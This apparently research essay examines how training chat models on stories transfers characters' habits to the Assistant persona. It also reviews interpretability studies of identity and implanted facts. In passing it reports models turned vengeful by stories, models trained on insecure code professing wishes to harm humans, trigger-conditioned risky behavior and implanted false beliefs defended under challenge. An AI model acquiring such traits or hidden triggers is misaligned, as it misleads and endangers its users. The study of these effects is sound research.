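To test whether it matters who has the trait, the researchers gave two kinds of character different reactions to the same event, a setup they call rival pairs, and looked at which reaction the Assistant picked up.

1. They wrote 4,000 stories with a friendly, useful helper and 4,000 with a contrasting character, such as a dismissive one who wants the conversation to end.
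2. In half of the stories of each kind, the person asking for help firmly forbids something, as in "whatever you do, don't use that library". The friendly helper then begins to work facts about bees into every reply, while the dismissive one does the same with crows.
3. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on all 8,000 stories together.
4. They trained another model on stories with the animals swapped, so that the friendly helper talked about crows. Without the swap, they might have mistaken a general readiness to talk about bees for the influence of the friendly helper.
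5. They had a simulated user chat with each model about an ordinary topic, such as a barbecue, and forbid something partway through.
6. Another language model scored how much unprompted bee and crow content followed, and the researchers averaged the results over both assignments of the animals.

The Assistant adopted the friendly helper's animal in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%, a difference the researchers call the affinity effect. If the model had only learned that animal facts follow a prohibition, bees and crows should have come up equally often. The friendly helper also had more influence than a sarcastic but useful helper, a saboteur who only seemed useful, and a peer who asked as many questions as he answered.

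The smallest gap was between the helper and the polite person asking for help, with about 30% for the helper's animal and 20% for the asker's. The person asking has the user's role in a conversation with an AI, so the 20% suggests that politeness, or some other shared quality, also matters.

The researchers repeated the experiment with rudeness as the trigger and pirate talk and Shakespearean English as the reactions. The helpful character again had more influence. The effect also appeared in the tests they repeated with GPT-4.1, though that model adopted the reactions less often overall.

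### Changing the persona

The Assistant might have picked up only the friendly helper's reaction because the models never learned the dismissive character's reaction in training. The researchers tested this by giving the trained models system prompts that asked for a different personality. One read, "You speak in a highly sarcastic, eye rolling style." None of the prompts mentioned an animal or a character from the stories.

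When asked for a dismissive persona, a model that had mostly brought up bees mostly brought up crows instead. Asking for a sarcastic persona had the same effect in models trained on stories about sarcastic helpers. The weights therefore stored both reactions, and the persona the model was playing determined which one appeared. Prompts for a saboteur and a peer had weaker effects and mostly suppressed mentions of the friendly helper's animal.

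The dismissive prompt also reversed the result in models whose rival character was sarcastic but useful, even though their stories contained no dismissive characters. A dismissive persona is closer to a sarcastic helper than to a friendly one, and the models adopted the closer character's reaction.

The researchers also varied the resemblance in steps. They wrote stories about a helper who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended each reply with a sentence in French, and paired this helper with the usual friendly one. They then wrote system prompts asking for one, two or all three of these features. As they added features, the unusual helper's animal tended to appear more often and the friendly helper's less often, whether they began with the sarcasm or the French. With two features, the unusual helper's animal was already more common.

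In a final variation, the researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the stories as plain text, without a user or an Assistant. To give it a persona, they opened the test prompt with one of two sets of sample dialogues. Earlier researchers had used the first set to elicit a helpful AI assistant. The second featured Fred, an irritable man who would rather be watching television. The helpful persona adopted the friendly helper's reaction more often than the rival's in all five pairs. Fred adopted the sarcastic and dismissive characters' reactions more often, but he still adopted the helper's more often than those of the peer or the person asking for help.

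This shows that the effect doesn't depend on the Assistant having narrated the stories in training, or on the model having a settled identity. In base models, though, the effect became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pre-training data, and it almost disappeared when the user's first message contained the prohibition. By contrast, simple triggered behaviors in the finetuned chat models persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary conversations.

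### Harvard sweatshirts

Friendly and dismissive characters differ in many ways besides their attitude. For example, a dismissive character gives short replies, while the Assistant normally gives longer ones. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which the two kinds of character differed in only one detail.

The researchers wrote stories in which small objects, such as a sweatshirt or a mug, link the helper to a university. They left the university's name blank until the stories were finished, then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. When the other character says he is confused, the helper starts referring to otters or octopuses. As before, they swapped the animals in a second, otherwise identical set of stories. The table shows how often the models picked up each helper's animal.

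| Model and training | Helper from an elite university | Helper from another university |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 7,216 stories | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 7,216 stories | 44.7% | 13.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 2,800 stories, each read three times | 65.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6, 7,216 stories, with a learning rate five times as high | 26.5% | 23.3% |

At the higher learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the weights, the difference between the universities nearly vanished. The main experiment with friendly and dismissive helpers used the same rate and found a large gap, so a university's prestige appears to have less influence than a helpful manner. GPT-4.1 favored the elite helper in all six versions that varied the animals and the amount of narration, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

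The effect also extended to opinions. In another set of stories, one character argues either that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority or that people alive today should come first. GPT-4.1 favored future generations in 55% of its answers to open questions when the characters from elite universities argued for that side, and in 21% when they argued for people alive today. It favored future generations in 28% of answers when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

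The researchers infer that the model represents the Assistant as more like a graduate of an elite university, although nobody trained the model to give the Assistant that background. They suggest this may be a side effect of its technical knowledge. They also note ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university.

The model may instead give more weight to prestigious people's opinions. The researchers doubt this because Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of the people behind an invented claim made little difference to whether a model came to believe it. Deference also seems a poor explanation for the otter result. But famous universities appear far more often in pre-training text, so the model may simply learn new facts more easily about a person from Harvard than about one from Wichita State. If so, the gap would not be evidence about the Assistant.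 The researchers could test this by asking the trained model to play a Wichita State graduate. If resemblance causes the effect, the animal should switch, as it did when they asked for a dismissive persona.

### Patterns in words and patterns inside the network

*Story Imprinting* gives several reasons why learned patterns in the stories' wording can't explain the results. Models trained on thousands of similar stories are bound to learn some of these patterns, and if "crow" always appears soon after "don't", a model may repeat that pattern anywhere. But insults and harmful advice were worded differently in each story and came up in new situations in the tests. The spreadsheet stories contained no statement of preference to copy. In the rival pairs, the same trigger led to two animals equally often, so the trigger's wording can't explain why one won. Kimi-K2.6 also reacted, though less often,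 to a prohibition in the user's first message, while in the stories the prohibition always came later.

The model may represent what kind of character is speaking, rather than just matching the style of the Assistant's earlier replies, which sound like the friendly helper's. Its reaction to a first message is evidence for this, because the Assistant had not yet written anything. The universities are better evidence, because the two versions of a story were otherwise identical and the test conversations had nothing to do with universities.

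The researchers describe what happens as pattern matching on the network's internal, or "latent", states instead of on words. Let L_T(x) be the internal state just after the trigger T has appeared in a text x, and let B be the behavior that follows. The stories teach the model that

L_T(story) → B,

and the model then produces B in a conversation to the extent that

similarity(L_T(story), L_T(conversation))

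is high. The internal state reflects what has happened so far, including how the helper has behaved. A friendly helper who has just been told not to do something therefore leaves the network in a state closer to that of the Assistant in the same position.

This is still a kind of association, but the cue is an internal state, whereas in the association account of Pangolin it is a word. The researchers don't say how to compute the similarity, so the term is partly a name for whatever makes the behavior transfer. Similarity would explain more if someone measured it separately from the transfer and used it to predict which traits would transfer. The experiment with sarcasm, lists and French is a step toward this, because the researchers chose the features in advance and the results mostly followed the order they predicted.

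### Resemblance and identification

If the model believed it was the friendly helper, it should have adopted the helper's traits and none of the dismissive character's. If it reacted to a name, it should have adopted neither character's traits, because the test conversations contained no names from the stories. The researchers found that the Assistant took a lot from characters much like it and a little from others, and that the balance shifted as the persona changed. Of the four accounts, only the similarity account predicts this.

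A defender of self-identification could reply that resemblance is a weak form of self-identification. People say they identify with a character in a novel without believing they are that character, and may pick up some of the character's habits. On this view, the model has something like the belief "I am that sort of person", and the 50% and 10% reflect how strongly it holds that belief about each kind of character.

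This changes what the account claims. Someone who believes he is Brad Pitt will apply everything he learns about Pitt to himself, including facts that don't suit him, but someone who merely resembles Pitt has no reason to take Pitt's medication. The account used self-identification to explain how a fact about a particular individual can give a person a reason to act, and resemblance can't explain that. If resemblance counts as identification, so does almost any influence of a text on a reader's behavior, and no result could count against the account.

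A belief about belonging to a group, such as "I am an AI", would be closer to the original idea. But if that belief explained the behavior, stories about AIs should influence the models much more than stories about humans. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better. The finetuned models also kept identifying as AIs even while giving a vengeful human's advice, though in a few cases a model began writing a story or sounded slightly more human after the trigger.

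A stronger reply is that the stories could not have tested self-identification, because they had no individual for the model to identify with. Resemblance can clearly carry behavior over without a name, but that doesn't mean it did in the Pangolin experiments. All ten chatbots there were AI assistants, so resemblance to the Assistant can't explain why a name triggered one task and not the other nine.

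### The Persona Selection Model

The researchers think their results may conflict with the Persona Selection Model, a theory Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. According to this theory, post-training selects the Assistant from the characters the model learned to play in pre-training and refines it, and the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves.

The theory also predicts how further training will change the Assistant. If a developer trains a model to respond to the input x with the output y, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

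This explains why models trained to write insecure code can start to say that they want to harm humans. On this theory, a person who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. It also explains why models trained to use archaic names for birds may state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Sharan Maiya, who led an open-source project on shaping models' characters, says that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training".

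The same training doesn't make the model broadly malicious if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it on request shows only that the Assistant is obliging. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act rather than to bully.

After training on stories about a vengeful helper, the Assistant itself became vengeful when insulted. This is hard to explain by selection, because the case seems much like the school play. The user asks for a story and the Assistant writes one, so the training should be evidence only that the Assistant writes stories on request. The bees and crows are also hard to explain by selection, because a person who responds to a prohibition by talking about bees is not a familiar type that could have appeared in the pre-training data. The researchers conclude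 that the stories attached a new habit to a kind of character, whereas under the theory one would expect a shift toward some existing character.

The Assistant's authorship of the stories doesn't explain the results for the rival pairs or the base model. A defender might say that the Assistant takes on some of its characters' behavior because what an author writes reveals something about the author. But in the rival pairs, the Assistant wrote as many stories about dismissive characters as about friendly ones, and the base model read the stories as plain text, with no Assistant writing them.

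Marks and colleagues read the Pangolin result as a case of a model learning what the Assistant is like from ordinary text, and that reading gives a better answer here. If the model builds its picture of the Assistant partly from its picture of helpful, knowledgeable people, then stories in which such people turn on those who insult them will change the Assistant too. Post-training would still have selected the same character, but the traits that make up that character would have changed. This explains the affinity effect and fits interpretability research that finds shared internal representations for the Assistant and human characters.

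If this answer is right, asking what sort of character would write a given reply is not enough to predict what training will do, because the model may also learn from characters the Assistant merely describes. The theory would then need a rule for how much each character counts. The affinity effect is a start on such a rule, so the researchers' results may add to the theory instead of refuting it.

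Marks and colleagues also found traits spreading in the other direction, from the Assistant to another character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that announced a coin flip and broke off just before the result. Heads would mean a harmless probability problem, and tails a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, following the Assistant's preferences even though it was writing the user's words. Over many versions of this test, its base model gave the two results about equal probability. One explanation they consider is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. If traits can leak out of the Assistant, it would not be very surprising if they could also leak in, though leakage alone doesn't predict that friendly helpers would have more influence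 than dismissive ones.

The comparison between AI and human characters could be a bigger problem for the theory. Marks and colleagues recommend stories about admirable AIs because they expect the Assistant, once it has learned that it is an AI, to draw on the AIs it has read about. If a larger experiment confirmed that AI characters have no more influence than human characters with the same manner, stories about kind and competent people might work just as well. Stories about polite experts with bad habits could then also cause unwanted behavior, even if no AI appears in them.

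## Evidence from inside the network

Every test so far has relied on what models write, but a model may write the same words whether it believes it is Pangolin or only predicts Pangolin's lines. The processes that produce the words should still differ. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network between the prompt and the reply. None of the studies below used the Pangolin descriptions, but they examined related cases, such as invented people, disguised cities and chat models told to act as a janitor or a dog.

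### The tools

A network processes text in a stack of layers. After each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and often find that a particular direction in the space corresponds to an idea, such as caution.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts information from a model's activations. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, trained probes on their invented biographies. A probe can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

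Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular information in its activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that names Pangolin, the chatbot described as replying in German, and one that names Narwhal, and copies the activations at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second. If the second reply then switches to German, those activations carried information that determines the reply's language.

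A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it writes. They can get one by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from the average on another, or by training the vector until it has the effect they want.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features match something a person can name, and researchers can check what a feature does by steering with it.

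### What each account predicts

If the association account is right, the tokens of the name trigger the behavior directly. Replacing the activations at "Pangolin" with those of an unfamiliar name should then stop the model from responding in German, whether the prompt makes Pangolin the speaker or only mentions it.

On the character-prediction account, the name makes the network retrieve a stored character, including its maker and other attributes, and use it to predict that character's words. If so, the stored character should influence the output about equally strongly under "How would Pangolin respond?" and "You are Pangolin".

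The self-identification account also requires a representation of the speaker that doesn't depend on the speaker's name. The prompt or the training data would link the name "Pangolin" to it. Because the model would use the same representation to answer any question about itself, changing it should change the language of the reply as well as the name and maker the model gives. The change should not affect what the model writes when a prompt asks about another chatbot.

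The similarity account does not involve a path from the chatbot's name to the behavior. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the behavior should get stronger as the model's activations for its current persona get closer to its activations for the characters that showed the behavior.

Association and character prediction both start from the name. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether the path from the name to the German depends on who is speaking, and whether Pangolin's other attributes appear along with the German.

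### How a model stores and reuses a finetuned fact

Models seem to recall facts about a subject in stages. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the early and middle layers enrich the activations at the subject's tokens with many related terms. Attention, which moves information between tokens, then lets the last token before the answer extract the one attribute needed to answer the question. If the same happens with Pangolin, the activations at the name's tokens would represent both "German" and "Latent", and the rest of the prompt would determine which of them reaches the reply. That would look more like consulting a stored character than linking a name directly to a language.

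*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes copying selected weights from a finetuned model into the original to see which ones the model needs to produce a new fact about someone, such as who co-starred with the actress Zendaya. Some of the new information enters while the model reads the name, and some enters only at the last token before the answer. Depending on the case, models needed both routes or only one. So even if the name "Pangolin" triggered the German replies, patching the activations at the name might not stop them, because the model could link the name to German at the end of the prompt.

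Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, examined how a model draws a consequence from a new fact. They finetuned OLMo-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then tested whether it knew which language people in John Doe's city speak. To find out where the network had stored the fact, they estimated how much the answer would improve if they gave a single component C of the original model its finetuned weights:

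I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R,

where R is a score for the correct answer, such as its log-probability, W_C stands for the component's original weights and W′_C for the finetuned ones. The high values were in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of "John Doe". A similar measurement indicated that late layers, at the last token of the prompt, turned the retrieved city into a language.

Feng and colleagues then reversed the order. They taught the model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked it for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model already knew the first step, from the temple to the city, and the new fact supplied the second. This time the important changes were in the late layers.

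To check this, they froze some of the layers during finetuning. The table shows where the model ranked the correct answer, on average, among all possible answers. The best rank is 0, and a model that hasn't learned the facts averages a little over 9.

| Layers frozen during finetuning | New fact needed for the first step | New fact needed for the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
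| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the models had learned the stated facts perfectly and could repeat them. Freezing layers affected only what they could do with the facts. The 2023 models that recited Pangolin's description but still replied in English may likewise have stored it where they could use it to complete a sentence but not to choose a language.

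### Whether the model passes through the middle step

If a model passes the two-hop test by linking the alias to Pangolin and then Pangolin to German, something in the network should represent Pangolin between the two steps.

The evidence from Feng and colleagues favors two steps, in which the model first recalls Tokyo and then uses it. The components that mattered for the first fact were in different places from those that mattered for the second, in the order this account predicts. They note that Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues had found a similar pattern for facts from pre-training, with the first recall in the early-middle layers at the last token of the subject and the second in the late layers at the end of the prompt. Feng and colleagues found that the earlier tokens of a name also store information. Their scores identify which parts of the network matter, but don't directly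 detect "Tokyo" in the activations.

The alias test is harder than these because both of its facts are new to the model. The model would need the link from alias to name in its early layers and the link from name to German in its late ones. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning stores a fact in both places, which makes this possible. Researchers could test this two-step explanation by freezing the last layers while teaching a model what Pangolin does. The model should still be able to state that Pangolin answers in German, but it should fail when the prompt gives only the alias. If it passed anyway, that would count against the explanation.

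Feng and colleagues also studied how models acquire the ability to draw consequences from facts. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the facts before the implications, or learned both together, could later draw the same kind of implication for new people. Models that learned the same sentences with the implications first were much worse at it. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to extract a stored fact when it is trained on a consequence of something it already knows, and that if it is trained on the consequence first, it can only memorize it.

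They isolated this ability in the weights. They subtracted the weights of a model that had learned only the facts from those of the same model after it had also learned the implications, and added the difference to a model trained on other facts:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F).

F is the original set of facts, and F′ pairs the same people with different cities. The grafted model gave the correct implications of F′ an average rank of 1.13, compared with 9.13 without the graft. A control graft from a model that had learned only the implications gave an average rank of 8.38. So the model's ability to draw implications was partly separate from the facts it drew them from.

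This gives a plausible explanation of how the German reply arose. In pre-training, a model often reads about a person and then reads what that person says. A text may mention that a woman comes from Hamburg before quoting her in German. To predict the quotation well, the model must use the stored description to produce speech, whoever the speaker is. Finetuning on Pangolin's descriptions would only have to store a new fact in a form that this mechanism can use. The explanation doesn't require the model to represent itself, so it supports character prediction more than self-identification. It remains a guess about chatbots, because Feng and colleagues tested only single-word implications such as "tiger", and the model never had to change how it wrote.

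Imran and colleagues relied on the ordering result when they taught GPT-4o its descriptions of Axolotl before any answers full of vowels.

Some facts may be harder to reuse than others for reasons that training order doesn't explain. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. One test teaches a model an arbitrary pairing, Paris with "crab", and checks whether it extends the pairing to Munich. Generalization was best predicted by whether a simple linear function could read the fact off the activations before finetuning, which was a better predictor than how well the model could recall the fact. A similar check might explain why Davinci acted on its descriptions of Raccoon and Aardvark but ignored Pangolin's. Probing the activations at the chatbot's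 name could show whether the antonym task was easier to read there than the German one.

### Adding one direction

Finetuning can sometimes do something much simpler than storing a fact and building a way to retrieve it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* covers four tasks in Google's Gemma 3 12B. One is Betley and colleagues' test with risky and safe choices. In another, the model reads distances and compass directions between real cities and a place labeled, for example, "City 12345", and must identify that place. In a third, it sees inputs and outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name and must describe the function.

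The researchers finetuned the model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For an input x to a layer, the correction adds

(α/r) · B · A · x

to the layer's output, where A and B are learned matrices, r is their rank and α sets the scale. If r is 1, then A · x is a single number, so the correction always points along B and the input can only make it longer, shorter or reversed. The researchers used a rank of 64, which lets the correction point in different directions for different inputs.

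In practice, the correction's direction hardly varied. The researchers compared the correction vectors at the last 20 tokens of each of two texts, a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and almost all 40 lay along the same line. Adding a single vector in that direction to the original model also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably for the function task. They then trained a steering vector directly, without finetuning, and it did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks about risk, cities and functions.

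For the model that had learned to play safe, the ten words that the vector raised the probability of most included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", along with "clarinet". The base model already had a representation of caution that affects many kinds of answer, and finetuning seems to have switched it on. If so, the same representation leads the model both to describe itself as cautious and to choose the guaranteed $50.

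By contrast, the researchers added the vectors for cities and functions only at the tokens of the code name. With such a vector, the model responds to "City 12345" as if it were Tokyo and can answer further questions about the city, so the vector gives the name more than a link to one word. But the vector was hard to recognize. It didn't resemble the difference between the activations for the real city and those for the code name, and training it again from a different random start gave a different vector.

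### Could a direction carry a belief about identity?

A single direction that is always active seems a poor way to store ten chatbots with ten different behaviors, because it would push either all replies toward German or none of them. The 2023 models matched each task to a chatbot's name, so whatever they had learned must have depended on the name in the prompt.

This argument is not conclusive. In the fourth task in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers produced this conditional behavior by adding a vector whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changed what the last token attended to, which gave the trigger an effect it would not otherwise have had. However, that model couldn't report its own trigger, so it had not generalized out of context.

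The model more likely represents Pangolin with a vector at the name's tokens, like the one for "City 12345". That vector would make the name stand for a chatbot that answers in German. Both association and character prediction can use that fact about Pangolin. A model could have the vector and still treat Pangolin as a chatbot other than itself.

A single direction could still represent an identity. Suppose finetuning added to every conversation a vector that marked the speaker as Pangolin. That vector would represent identity if it changed answers about "you", such as the model's name and maker, but not answers about other people. The risk vector hasn't passed such a test, and it may represent risk in general, since Betley and colleagues' risk-trained models partly extended the trait to "my friend Lucy".

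In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for what a model's reports about itself have in common. Using open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, they repeated three of Betley and colleagues' experiments, on risky choices, insecure code and the word game Make Me Say (with "ring" and "spring" as the secret words). They trained the models with a rank-1 LoRA in one layer, then replaced the LoRA with a single trained vector. The table shows the share of answers in which a model correctly described its trained behavior.

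| What the researchers added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA of rank 32 in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| LoRA of rank 1 in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Finetuning at rank 1 could only move the activations along one line, so the finding that one vector could replace it is less surprising than in the earlier study. The last row also shows that the vector can be the same for every input.

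Bozoukov and colleagues then compared the vectors for risk and for insecure code in one model and found them close to perpendicular. Removing the part of the risk vector that it shared with the code vector barely changed the model's reports about risk. When they used one topic's vector for the other topic, the model's self-reports were correct only 10% to 22% of the time. They conclude that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" that depend on the context, without a unified sense of awareness.

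I think this reads too much into the geometry. A person's belief that she takes risks and her belief that she writes careless code also have little in common except that both are about her. Similarly, a model could attach traits to a single representation of the speaker, and the vectors for two unrelated traits could still be perpendicular. The vectors might hold only the traits, while the representation of the speaker was there before finetuning. The results are evidence against a special direction for self-knowledge that finetuning switches on, but a model could still have a shared representation of the speaker, which the self-identification account requires.

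### Identity and role in chat models

Two studies from 2026 looked more directly for representations of the speaker, though in models that had learned their characters from prompts and ordinary training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, from "editor" to "leviathan", and asked each role the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations over the replies to get a vector for each role, then looked for the main ways the vectors differed.

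In all three models, roles differed most along a dimension running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end of this dimension but somewhere in the middle of the other main ones. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for roles that the model had played completely.

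The researchers then took 50 roles close to the Assistant's end and asked models questions such as "What is your name?" When told it was a debugger, Qwen said that its name was Qwen and that Tongyi Lab had developed it. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant, Qwen answered the same prompt as "Alex Carter", a developer and debugger with over a decade of experience. In the economist role, a model that had called itself an Alibaba product now claimed to be a native of São Paulo. When the researchers pushed the activations further, the models often wrote mystical prose, and one in the debugger role prayed to the god of the code.

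So a model can take on a role without changing its identity. An ordinary chat model can accept the job of debugger and keep its own name, and researchers can change how far it also takes on a new life story by intervening inside the network. A model that has read "You are Pangolin" might likewise answer in German, as Pangolin does, while representing itself as Qwen. The comparison is imperfect, because Qwen can work as a debugger and still be Qwen, while "Pangolin" is the name of a rival product.

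The axis can't be the representation of the speaker that self-identification requires, because it records how far the model is from the Assistant without distinguishing Alex Carter from a ghost. The model's position on the axis also changes quickly. In long conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved it away from the Assistant, while coding kept it near the Assistant. If a model's sense of which character it is playing behaves in the same way, the model might have to form the belief that it is Pangolin again at every turn.

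Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's representation of the speaker into features. They compared three situations in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model. In the first, it answered as itself. In the second, a system prompt told it that it was Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or Poppy, a dog. In the third, it wrote stories with characters it invented. The users' messages were full of emotion, to bring out differences between the speakers. They collected features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I", discarded those that didn't distinguish the situations, and steered with the rest to see what each did.

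Some of these features affect the model's identity, and others affect only its manner. When the model plays a janitor or a dog, strengthening one kind of feature makes the character act like an assistant, offering help or asking whether the user has any questions, but it remains a janitor or a dog. Strengthening another kind makes characters describe themselves as artificial, or as a language model developed by Google. A trait of the Assistant can therefore spread to another character without the Assistant's identity. This parallels, in the model's activations, what the similarity account claims about behavior.

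The identity features also stayed active when the model played a character. One that promotes descriptions of the speaker as an artificial construct or language model fired in 47% to 99% of the samples, depending on the character. A narrower one for Gemma as Google's model fired in 11% to 68%, but in at most 2.2% of stories. Roleplay also activated two features that Danilov and colleagues associate with an "immersive simulation mode". The clearer of the two fired in 8% of the samples when the model spoke as itself, in 91% to 100% when it played a character, and in all of them when a user asked for a story. Suppressing both features made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray Jamy.

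Danilov and colleagues conclude that a roleplay persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds things to it, whereas characters in stories lack that core. For story characters, their evidence fits the character prediction account well. For roleplay, it suggests that telling a model "You are Pangolin" doesn't replace whoever the model was before. But a feature that makes a dog character mention Google when researchers amplify it may have little effect at its normal strength, so its activity doesn't prove that the model still takes itself to be Gemma. The researchers also deliberately dropped features that were about equally active in all the situations. This filter could have removed a general representation of "whoever is speaking now", which the self-identification account most depends on.

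Both studies assigned characters in the prompt. Neither trained a model on descriptions of a character and then checked which features the character's name activated.

### Whether implanted facts look like knowledge

Self-identification and character prediction both assume that the model has accepted the description of Pangolin as true. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models accept invented facts as true, though their facts were about cakes, concrete and gravity. They define "belief depth" by three criteria: the model uses the fact in related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it as it represents genuine knowledge.

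Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by plausibility. They challenged the model either by telling it that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had learned the fact from synthetic documents mostly held on to it, unless it was blatantly false, like one about gravity. Some tried to persuade the model arguing against them. Models that had only read the claim in a system prompt often gave it up. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

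Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied it to the implanted facts and counted a success only when it classified the invented claim as true and the real one as false. This happened for most facts, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. Since the model abandoned prompted facts when challenged, passing this probe is a weak sign of belief.

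A stricter probe gave a more mixed result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probe still told most of the false facts apart from true ones, but it failed on all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and on three of the five from before, which were the most plausible facts.

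Even when the probe succeeded, it might have been detecting something other than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined such a probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. Documents about an invented world contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

"Pangolin answers in German" is more like the plausible facts. No earlier text contradicts it, so a model trained on enough varied documents would probably store it much like ordinary knowledge. "I am Pangolin" contradicts something a chat model has learned thoroughly, because its developers have trained it to say that it is Llama or Qwen. Facts that contradicted thoroughly learned knowledge were the ones that failed in Slocum and colleagues' tests. They implanted no claims about the model itself, so applying that result to "I am Pangolin"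 is an extrapolation. A probe for this claim would also need training on true and false statements in the first person, because one trained on general knowledge may not apply to them.

### A patching experiment on Pangolin

Researchers could compare the accounts by changing the network's internal representation of the speaker while leaving the prompt unchanged. The experiment needs two chatbots that speak different languages and have different makers.

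1. Train an open chat model on varied descriptions saying that Pangolin, from Latent, answers in German and that Barracuda, from Reshape, answers in French. Include no demonstrations.
2. Invent 50 other names that appear in no training document. Prompt the model with "You are" and each name, ask who it is, and look for a few directions in the activations, at the last token before the reply, that decide which name it gives. Copying their values from one conversation to another should change the name. Because these names have no behaviors attached, the search can't simply find a direction for German.
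3. Prompt the model with "You are Pangolin" and a question about the weather, and record the values along those directions.
4. Copy these values into conversations that mention only Barracuda. In some, the prompt begins "You are Barracuda", and the user asks about the weather or about the model's maker. In others, the prompt assigns no identity and asks how Barracuda would respond to the question about the weather.

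The table shows what each account predicts after the patch.

| Account | "You are Barracuda": language of the reply | "You are Barracuda": maker | "How would Barracuda respond?": language of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | French | Reshape | French |
| Character prediction | German | Latent | German |
| Self-identification | German | Latent | French |
| Similarity | No change | No change | No change |

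The last column separates the two accounts that behavioral tests have the most trouble telling apart. If the network only tracks whose words come next, the patch puts Pangolin in that position under either prompt, and the reply turns German. If the patched directions represent the model itself, the patch makes the model take itself to be Pangolin, but it can still say what Barracuda would answer. Imran and colleagues' 100 wordings of a question about the model's name and behavior would be a convenient way to check whether its other answers about itself also changed. If the model replied in German but still gave Reshape as its maker, that would fit neither account and would suggest that the name and the behavior are separate habits.

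No published study seems to have run this experiment, perhaps because a failure would be hard to interpret. The network might retrieve "French" while processing "Barracuda", before it computes who is speaking, and a patch at the end of the prompt would then come too late whichever account is right. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several layers and also patch the name's tokens. They would also need a model that already answers reliably in German as Pangolin. Davinci never did so with the main prompt of 2023, so a first attempt might work better with Aardvark's calling codes.
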